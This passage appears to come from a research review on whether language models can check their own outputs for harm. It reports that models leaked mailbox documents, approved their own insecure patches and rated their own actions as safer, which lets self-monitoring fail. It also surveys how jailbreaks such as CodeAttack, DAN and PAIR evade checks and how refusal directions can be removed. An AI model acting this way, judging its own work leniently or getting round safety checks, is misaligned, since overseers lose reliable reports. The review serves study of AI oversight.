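The check was weakest against requests disguised as code. Gemma 2 caught only 5 of the 48 responses that counted as successful attacks, and Qwen2.5 caught 9 of 50, but Llama 3.1 caught 37 of 50.

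This is probably because the disguise carries over into the response. A nonsense suffix affects how the model answers, but the answer is ordinary text that is easy to recognise as harmful. A response to CodeAttack, by contrast, looks like a program with the harmful instructions inside it. A response to ReNeLLM can look like a completed table. After the check, ReNeLLM had the second-highest success rate for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

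Fictional framing also carries over from the prompt to the response, but it may hide the harm less. In one example, Llama 3.1 answered an AutoDAN prompt with a character's internal monologue, which had a heading about a strategy for hacking into a government database, followed by numbered steps.

Ding and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to rewrite the code as plain prose and have the model check it again. Phute and colleagues had already suggested summarising a response before the check, though mainly to improve accuracy in general.

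The attack success rates in the table also depend on matching responses to a list of refusal phrases, a method that can be badly wrong. Without the check, GPT-4o gave Gemma 2's responses to GPTFuzzer an average harm score of 4.76 out of 5, yet only 26 of the 50 counted as successful attacks under the phrase list. Even if all 26 scored 5, at least 21 of the other 24 must have scored above 1, the score for a harmless response. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a phrase-matching program similarly missed most of the unsafe responses.

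Gemma 2's average harm score against GPTFuzzer fell to 1 after the check, so the phrase list understated how well the check worked there. On code, the check failed by both measures. Responses to CodeAttack still had average harm scores of 3.36 for Gemma 2 and 4.10 for Qwen2.5 after the check, compared with 1.78 for Llama 3.1.

Larger commercial models missed some harm too. In a smaller test with only the ReNeLLM and DeepInception attacks, the check cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 8% for GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 26% for GPT-4o. These attacks rarely succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it caught only 2 of the 13 responses that counted as successes.

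### What the 2026 tests add

Bayoumi and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of a phrase list to decide which responses were harmful. They gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B 300 requests from HarmBench, along with instructions that the models should treat the user's message as data and remember their safety obligations. Each model then checked its own response. The researchers kept the responses that the check had blocked so they could measure the effect of the check separately from that of the instructions.

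The check reduced the share of Qwen2.5's responses that the classifier counted as harmful from 18.3% to 9.7%, so the model caught about 26 of 55 harmful responses, or 47%. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 6% to 4%, so that model caught about 6 of 18.

These catch rates are far below the 98% that Phute and colleagues reported, partly because the tests differ. The added instructions had already prevented some harmful responses, and the remaining ones may have been harder to recognise. The HarmBench classifier may also have wrongly flagged some of the responses counted as missed.

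The check also gave less protection against repeated attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues had another model rewrite its prompt after each failure, up to ten times. With both the instructions and the check in place, the attacking model eventually succeeded on 45% of the requests with Qwen2.5 and 11.7% with Llama 3.1. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 64% of the time. The figure for Qwen2.5 was lower, presumably because the attack was consistently less likely to succeed on some requests.

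In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defences, including one called Self-Eval. They tried nine jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 requests each, and judged success using GPT-5 mini and manual verification. Self-Eval cut the average attack success rate from 34% to 17.8%. Brown and colleagues used "self-evaluation" for checks on both requests and responses, so these results may not be directly comparable with the others in this section.

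Code may not be the hardest disguise for a model to see through. Self-Eval reduced the success rate of CodeChameleon, which also uses code, from 62% to 22%, but it reduced the rate for TAP, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, only from 40% to 38%. The rate for AutoDAN fell from 76% to 44%, whereas Ding and colleagues had found a drop from 60% to 6% for the same model. The exact prompts, the wording of the check and the definition of success probably matter as much as the type of disguise.

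When a model acts as an agent, a check on its final response can also come too late, because the agent may already have done something it can't undo, such as sending an email. In a separate test with harmful multi-step tasks, Mia and colleagues found that Self-Eval reduced the share of harmful final responses to zero under all three attacks. But under one of those attacks, 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, about the same as without the defence.

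The models in these two studies are small, and most date from 2024. No comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have been published, so it's unclear whether those models would miss the same kinds of harm.

### The cost of false alarms

A model can catch more harm by flagging more responses of every kind, including harmless ones, so its catch rate alone is weak evidence of good judgment. Ding and colleagues measured how the check affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Gemma 2's score fell from 69% to 50% with the check in place.

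The researchers had turned off random variation, so the model gave the same answers with and without the check. Its score could fall only when the check replaced a correct answer with a refusal. Gemma 2 lost 19 of its 69 points, so it must have flagged about 28% of its own correct exam answers as harmful.

| Model | MMLU without the check | MMLU with the check | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
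| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 50% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 74% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 66% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 82% | 7% |

Llama 3.1 caught more harm than Gemma 2 and lost fewer correct answers, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Qwen2.5 caught the least harm of the three small models but also raised the fewest false alarms.

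Some exam questions deal with sensitive subjects, which might explain part of the loss. But Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 88% to 77%.

Other studies found much lower rates of wrongful refusal. Bayoumi and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests written to resemble harmful ones. The check caused Qwen2.5 to wrongly refuse 16 of these requests (about 6%) and Llama 3.1 to wrongly refuse 4 (about 2%). The added instructions caused most of the other wrongful refusals.

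The lower figures may be partly due to the wording of the prompt. Ding and colleagues asked "Does this describe harmful behaviour?" and had the model explain its verdict, while Bayoumi and colleagues asked for a one-word review. Llama 2's spreadsheet error showed that a small change to the prompt can greatly change the number of false alarms.

### Self-checks against human labels

Few studies compare a model's judgment of its own responses with a human rater's. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, does this for several models and also has them judge each other's responses. All the models agreed well with the human labels, but each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1 to 3 points lower on its own responses than on those of other models.

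The benchmark's creators see this as a sign that models have trouble detecting their own failures, but such a small gap could also arise because some models' responses are harder to judge than others. *CAREBench* (2026) looked for a similar bias in three leading models that graded responses about child safety, and found no strong tendency for them to grade responses from their own model family more leniently.

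A model may also refuse to give a verdict. In *UDHRBench*, the Arabic-focused model Fanar often refused to judge the most harmful content. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had to drop three OpenAI models from a test of LLM judges because content filters blocked the harmful examples. Anyone who uses self-checks has to decide how to count a refusal. Counting it as "harmful" is safer, but it would add false alarms if the model also refuses to judge harmless text.

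No published study appears to have collected verdicts from the model itself, a trained classifier and a human on the same responses. The test by Bayoumi and colleagues comes close, but human raters would still need to label the 73 responses that the classifier flagged and a sample of those it passed.

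## Do models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own?

Models often judge an action more leniently when the conversation shows it as something they have just done. The self-checks in the previous section mostly avoided this because a program first copied the response into a fresh context. Many working systems skip that step. For example, a user may ask a coding agent, in the same conversation, whether the change it just made is safe to merge.

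Khullar and colleagues found that an action's position in the conversation can affect a model's rating of it far more than telling the model who was responsible does.

### The same action in three positions

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. Text in an assistant turn looks like the model's own earlier work. Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed where it appeared.

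| Condition | Where the action appears | When the model rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's turn of a new conversation | In its first reply |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | After the user asks for a rating |
| Same turn | In the assistant's current turn | Later in the same reply |

Self-attribution bias means rating an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. For each action i, the researchers computed a simple difference:

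Δᵢ = (rating as the model's own action) − (rating in a fresh context)

Leniency appears as a negative difference on a scale of risk and a positive difference on a scale of correctness. Both ratings come from the same model, so detecting leniency doesn't require an outside judge, but the comparison can't show which rating is more accurate.

The researchers also varied who had produced the action. In "on-policy" tests, the model rated something it had generated. In "off-policy" tests, it rated text from another model or a person, which the researchers had placed in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it.

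The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several tasks. In one, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated their correctness. The software's tests showed whether each patch worked. In another, the researchers hid instructions in code comments to do something insecure, such as using an unsafe database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

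The computer-use tasks included the simulated mailbox with confidential documents and 200 ready-made scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.

### How large the effect is

The researchers report the AUROC of the correctness ratings, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 when the patch appeared in a previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The chance of ranking an incorrect patch above a correct one therefore rose from about 1% to about 8% and 11% in those two settings.

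AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding the same number of points to every patch's rating would not have changed it. It fell because incorrect patches gained more points than correct ones. Correct patches may have had less room to rise, but either way the ratings became less useful for catching mistakes.

In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own. All of these patches contained a vulnerability, so the extra approvals were errors, not just the result of a more relaxed standard.

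The largest drops were in Claude Opus 4's risk ratings of its own leaks from the mailbox, which sometimes fell from 9 or 10 to 0. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. The choice of actions may explain part of that imbalance. If most of the actions are risky, most fresh-context ratings will be high and have far more room to fall than to rise.

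The researchers also left out cases where the model denied having taken a harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. The model may have been most cautious in those cases, so leaving them out could make the average bias look larger than it is.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the AUROC figures. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches for comparison, but the text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor throughout. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is probably sound either way, because the paper gives both as on-policy figures, meaning that one model rated its own patches in both conditions.

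The inconsistency matters more for a second comparison, in which the patches came from a different model and the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the assistant's turn. If the caption is right, the 0.99 comes from Claude Sonnet 4 and the lower figures come from GPT-5, so a difference between the two raters could explain some of the gap.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss it

Better evidence comes from grids in which each model rated patches by every other model as well as its own. The shift between a fresh context and the assistant's turn was largest where the rater and the author were the same. In a LessWrong post about the study, the researchers add that models showed little leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context. For most pairs of models, the coding results follow this pattern:

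| | Patch in the user's turn | Patch in the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it | Little leniency | Strong leniency |
| Another model wrote it | No reason for leniency | Weak leniency |

The bias was strong only when the model had written the patch and the conversation also presented it as the model's own. Either condition alone had little effect.

Developers usually test a monitor (a model that checks actions for risk or errors) by measuring how well it tells apart a fixed set of good and bad actions, often from other models or people. Such a test never includes the one combination that produces strong leniency. If bad patches in the test set never score above 4 out of 10, a developer might decide to merge anything that scores 6 or more. But if the monitor scores its own bad patches three points higher in real use, some of them will pass.

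The bias can appear even when models judge actions they didn't generate. Khullar and colleagues also found substantial shifts in the 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, none of which contained the models' own actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 version of the study, reports that after researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

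With essays, false attribution often had the opposite effect. Ten models rated the harmfulness of text they hadn't written, and seven were harsher on average when it appeared as their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.7. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which describes lenient shifts as more common. Still, they suggest that a developer who tested a model only on text it hadn't written could conclude that the model judged itself too harshly.

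Some oversight methods already use the previous-turn format, which has this problem. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a researcher who works on "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct after finishing a task, said that confessions use this format.

### Telling a model "you wrote this"

Khullar and colleagues tested whether stating who wrote an insecure patch changes a model's risk rating of it. They showed models the patches in a fresh context and varied only whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. For any given model, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Placing the patch in the assistant's turn lowered the ratings by much more.

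A later study appears to contradict this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ideas. The prompt described each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the model's own, whether or not the model had actually chosen them. All ten models' ratings shifted in the same direction.

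Both studies may have found a small effect of similar size. A difference of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues consider the effect weak because the effect of position was so much larger.

Chae and colleagues also compared the models' scores for labelled sets with their scores for the same sets without labels. Six of the models raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered those of sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the other model's. Some of a model's apparent leniency towards itself can therefore be harshness towards other models.

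These effects may not carry over to judgments of harm. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the scores for feasibility. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four chatbots scored cyber defence plans after the researchers had swapped the names of the models that wrote them. The chatbots showed no sign of favouring plans that carried their own name, though each had only 27 comparisons.

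No one yet knows why position has so much more influence than a label. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training a model to act as a coherent agent may also make it defend what it has just done, much as people justify decisions they have already committed to. The model also has no particular reason to believe a label, which is only a claim in the user's message.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested another possibility, that the events leading up to the action may affect the rating. A planted comment that persuaded the model to write insecure code might also persuade it to approve the code. The grids are evidence against this being the full explanation, because other models' patches gained much less in the same position.

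The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of its code and found no consistent change in the bias, though it weakened with longer reasoning in some cases. They suspect that long reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model produced the action, which would make the action seem less like the model's own without improving its judgment.

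The failure is at least easy to avoid in principle, because moving the action to a fresh context removes most of it.

### Self-preference is a different bias

Self-attribution bias concerns two ratings of the same action, one when it appears as the model's own and one when it doesn't. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over someone else's, even when it isn't told who wrote either. A fresh context doesn't prevent self-preference, because the model favours the text itself. Family preference is a model's tendency to favour text from other models in the same developer's series.

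Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) first had people rate more than 5,000 responses, then tested whether each model scored its own responses higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and both also favoured other models from their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses more harshly than others'. The study excluded potentially harmful requests, so these results concern qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

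In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between pairs of responses by other models, so no judge saw its own. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen responses over those of other families by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi responses. This simple comparison can be misleading because Qwen's responses were the best overall and Yi's were the worst.

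The researchers therefore compared how often each model family's responses won under different judges. Qwen responses won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi responses, which won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Across the four families, the advantage from a same-family judge ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

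Models can favor their own work even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake about other models' programs. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct.

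A model could also produce such a result without favouring itself. If GPT-5 wrote a faulty program because it misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand the problem again when it checks the program. Other models' faulty programs will often be for problems that GPT-5 understands, so it will catch more of their errors. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they account for item difficulty, but self-preference may not explain the whole twentyfold ratio.

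*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this alternative by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer only because the question is hard, it should choose the other model's wrong answer about as often.

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% probability of being the better choice, only 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 31%, 5 points less than it gave other models'. When the researchers corrected the results of four earlier studies using this comparison with other models' wrong answers, only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant.

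A model checking its own work will miss mistakes whether it favours that work or can't recognise the mistakes. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding the author's identity might reduce favouritism but can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

### Recognition or familiarity?

In 2024, researchers proposed two explanations for self-preference. One was that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those written by two other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

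The researchers acknowledged that a correlation can't prove that recognition causes the preference. To test for causation more directly, they swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own, but only on one of two sets of news articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change on either set.

Models were also much worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one summary instead of a pair. GPT-4 hardly ever identified a single summary as its own, even when it was. A self-check for harm normally involves a single response, so results from comparing two texts may overstate how often a model recognises its own work in practice.

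The other explanation is that self-preference is a side effect of models favouring familiar, predictable text. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to a model, based on the probability the model assigns to each successive piece. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) found that most of the models it tested favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the response was their own.

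GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexity values from GPT-4, so they had no direct evidence that familiarity explained its behaviour.

Awuni and colleagues later found evidence that familiarity is part of the explanation. On average, their judges assigned each piece of text from their own family about twice the probability they assigned to text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that familiarity caused that part of the effect.

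In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, each model chose 20 ideas from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so no model was judging its own wording or style. Most models still gave their own choices higher scores on average. But after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores, no overall self-preference remained.

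Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since each model had characteristic choices that should have been familiar to it. But the explanation could equally be familiar wording, because their design prevented wording from having an effect.

Familiarity can't explain self-attribution bias by itself, because the text is the same in both conditions, but it may contribute. A model would be more likely to write its own patch than someone else's, so someone else's patch may be less convincing as the model's work when it is placed in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues also suspect that models recognise their own work, but they didn't identify how.

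### Do models favour themselves when grading harm?

Most research on self-preference concerns quality, not harm. *CAREBench*, the child-safety benchmark, is one of the few exceptions. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found no strong favouritism in a simple comparison of the failure rates each judge produced.

A more sensitive analysis did find some leniency toward responses from the judge's own model family. It used logistic regression to predict each of 7,489 verdicts from the judge, the model that wrote the response, and whether the two came from the same family. This accounts for some judges being stricter and some models giving worse responses. The coefficient for a shared family was −0.35, far too large to be due to chance, which means a shared family lowered the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 30%. A response with a 30% chance of an "unacceptable"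 verdict from an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance with a related one.

The analysis covered responses from five models, and the only one from each judge's own family was the judge itself. The result is therefore about self-preference when judges are not told which responses they wrote.

The effect was too small to change how the models ranked. It could have mattered for Claude Opus 4.6 in particular, because its scores make up 70% of the panel's combined score. But Opus 4.6's failure rate was still relatively low when the researchers removed it from the panel.

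Results for medical advice are more mixed. Pombal and colleagues had models check health-related responses against specific criteria and used the majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 was 54% more likely to wrongly favour its own responses than those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick was 29% less likely to. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that described a fault than a merit, which is a concern for harm checks because their criteria describe faults. It was also stronger for advice on when to seek emergency care than for factual accuracy.

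*MHSafeEval* found no sign that judges favoured their own model family when assessing simulated mental health counsellors, but its test was weak. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed on whether replies were harmful 60% of the time for an OpenAI counsellor and 62% of the time for a Gemini counsellor. These figures don't show which judge was more lenient towards each counsellor, and agreement this low suggests that at least one judge was unreliable.

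Even if a model clearly graded harm in its own responses more leniently, the cause could be its standards rather than favouritism. Developers train models on different views of what is acceptable, and this training shapes both how a model responds and how it grades. If a model has learned that it is fine to give a distressed teenager coping advice without referring them to a person, it will write such responses and also approve them. It would approve them from any other model too, but they would be more common among its own responses.

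*CAREBench* has 1,021 human labels that could help to separate these explanations. If a judge passes more of its own responses that people consider unacceptable, but is equally lenient towards similar responses from other models, the likely cause is a shared standard. Leniency only towards its own responses would make favouritism more plausible. The published regression doesn't include the human labels, so it can't distinguish between the two.

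## Why do models comply with requests that they themselves judge harmful?

Models often carry out requests that they call harmful when asked to judge them. One reason is that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes inside a model, so a jailbreak or further training can stop the refusals but leave the recognition in place. This doesn't explain every case, because some jailbreaks also keep the model from recognising the harm as it reads the request, and some reasoning models abandon their first judgment as they reason.

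### The gap between judging and answering

Ding and colleagues tested whether five open models comply with requests they judge harmful, using 500 jailbreak prompts from ReNeLLM, which disguises harmful requests as ordinary tasks. They gave each model every prompt twice, once with a question about whether it was harmful and once as an ordinary message. A GPT model then judged whether the responses were harmful.

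| Model | Called the prompt harmful | Responded safely | Called it harmful but responded harmfully | Harmful responses as a share of recognised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 79% | 94% |

Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 60% of the prompts it had called harmful and 38% of the harmful prompts it had missed, as would be expected if recognising harm usually led to refusal. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, with safe responses to 6% of the prompts it had recognised and 14% of those it had missed, though the 14% is based on only about 80 prompts.

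The gap between how often a model judges prompts harmful and how often it responds safely also depends on the type of jailbreak. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap ranged from 26 to 66 percentage points across four types. It was largest with DeepInception, which hides requests in nested stories. The model judged all of those prompts harmful but responded safely to only 34% of them.

The recognition rates may overstate how well the models recognize harmful prompts, because the test included no harmless prompts to reveal false alarms. This matters most for Gemma 2, which raised many false alarms when it checked its finished responses. Qwen2.5 7B raised far fewer, so its 84% recognition rate is more convincing.

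Models may also recognize harm partly because they are asked about it. Ding and colleagues measured each word's influence by deleting it from the prompt and seeing how the output changed. When Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 judged a prompt, about 33% of the words in the original harmful request were among the 15 most influential, compared with 16% when they answered it. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 30% and 21%.

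The models' internal activity changed in a similar way. Jailbreak prompts produced activity more like that of harmless requests than plain harmful requests did, and adding the question shifted it back towards that of harmful requests. So a model that calls a request harmful when asked may not have represented it as harmful when it complied.

A model that looks for harm before answering doesn't always refuse. Ding and colleagues wrote a two-part prompt that told the model to look for harm in the request and to refuse if it found any. They tested each part alone against the jailbreak attacks ReNeLLM and CodeAttack. The table shows GPT-4o's average harm score on a scale of 1 to 5.

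| Instructions added | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 4.78 | 4.55 |
| Look for harm | 2.05 | 2.48 | 1.72 |
| Refuse if the request is harmful | 3.58 | 2.01 | 2.12 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

Looking for harm lowered the scores by 2 to 3 points, but only the combination brought them close to 1. The full prompt lowered Gemma 2's score on the MMLU exam by only 3 points, far less than the check on finished responses had.

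### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of processing. Researchers look for a concept in these numbers by comparing averages:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

If a request's numbers lie far along this direction, the model is representing the request much as it represents other harmful ones. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to these numbers while it runs. If steering changes the output, the direction affects the model's behaviour rather than only correlating with it. These methods can help to explain why a model's answers and actions differ, but they don't produce self-assessments, because the model isn't answering a question about harm.

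Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as two distinct directions in their activations. Earlier research had found a direction that controls refusal, and people often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. The team compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting markers. They chose these points because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

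At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted looked like harmful requests that it had refused. By the end of the whole prompt, they looked like harmless requests that it had accepted. The model had apparently detected the harm but failed to refuse. Harmless requests that it had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But steering a harmless request along either direction made the model refuse, so counting refusals couldn't show that the directions did different things.

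Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the request was to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

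This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The evidence that the refusal direction does not affect judgment is weaker, because models also use "No" to refuse. In the researchers' example of a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct answer of "Certainly" to "No". When a reader of their LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* questioned what counted as a refusal, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely.

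A model's yes-or-no answer about harm can therefore reflect its refusal signal as well as its judgment. Anyone relying on such answers could check for this by asking the question in two forms, one where "no" means "harmful" and one where it means "harmless".

*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also found two directions, in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The directions were almost opposite in the early layers, but about as unrelated as two random directions in the deepest layers.

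To test whether recognizing harm is enough to cause a refusal, the researchers disabled the components that drive refusals and then strengthened the harm signal by increasing amounts. The responses became more explicit, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This suggests that recognition cannot cause a refusal without those components, though the result is less surprising given that they were disabled.

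When those components are working, however, Qwen and Mistral normally refuse requests they recognise as harmful. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about the best way to silence someone, which the models usually read as harmless. When the harm signal was strengthened, Qwen read 96% of the prompts as harmful and refused 94% of those. Mistral read 74% as harmful and refused 93% of those.

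Llama classified 42% of the prompts as harmful but refused only about 10% of those. It usually wrote something darker and added a warning. The researchers interpret this as a failure to act on harm that the model can detect. But half of the prompts asked for stories or descriptions, and a model can write a grim story without breaking any rule, so Llama may often have had no reason to refuse.

Adding the refusal direction to 100 harmless prompts from one dataset made Llama refuse 96 of them, Mistral 42 and Qwen 18. A single direction seems to control refusal much more completely in Llama than in the other two models.

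### Do jailbreaks hide the harm or block the refusal?

If recognizing harm normally leads a model to refuse, a jailbreak could work by weakening either the recognition or the refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that which one weakens depends on the jailbreak. They measured signals of both in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful attack, at the end of the prompt and early in the response. Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns.

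| Jailbreak | Disguise | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Tells the model to play a character without rules | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Has another model reword the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

Only the DAN results fit the explanation that the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. With PAIR and CodeAttack, the model showed little sign of recognising the harm until it had started to answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that by then the prompt has already committed the model to complying.

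The PAIR results are hard to explain with these two signals alone, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. They also contradict the researchers' summary, which says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

The weaker signals for CodeAttack may help explain why Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 so often missed harm in code when they checked their finished responses.

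Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, in both the prompt and the response. The average success rate of four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both models, and wrongful refusals didn't increase. The training also directly taught the models to refuse harmful requests, so we can't tell from comparing them with the original models how much of the improvement came from linking the signals.

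*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), a broader study, found that hiding the harm is common. It used 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and focused on the jailbreaks that worked, mostly in four older models that are easy to jailbreak. In most of the models, these jailbreaks clearly lowered the harm signal at the end of the request.

However, the size of the drop didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal more than most jailbreaks did, but it worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. The most successful jailbreak worked 97% of the time.

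To test the effect of the drop more directly, the researchers measured the average change each jailbreak made to the model's internal activations. They then subtracted that change while the model processed prompts that had succeeded with other jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, only about 2% of the prompts still worked. When the researchers left the part along the harmfulness direction out of the subtraction, 48% still worked, so hiding the harm was a large part of what the jailbreaks had in common. But in MPT 7B, leaving out that part only raised the share that worked from 5% to 7%.

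Ball and colleagues may have measured some of the refusal signal along with the harm signal. They checked their harmfulness direction by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues had found that the refusal direction also does this. When Ball and colleagues measured harm across the whole request instead of at its end, most models showed smaller drops.

This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that a strong harm signal remained in some jailbreaks. They used that signal in one model, Qwen2, to build a detector that caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 18%. The two studies also tested different models and jailbreaks, and neither claims that all jailbreaks work the same way.

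### When further training removes the refusals

A jailbreak leaves the model itself unchanged, but people with a copy of an open model can also alter it. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of altering Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In harmful supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate harmful answers that someone has written. In harmful reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from scores that favour the harmful ones. Removing a refusal direction means editing the model so that it can no longer use that internal signal to refuse.

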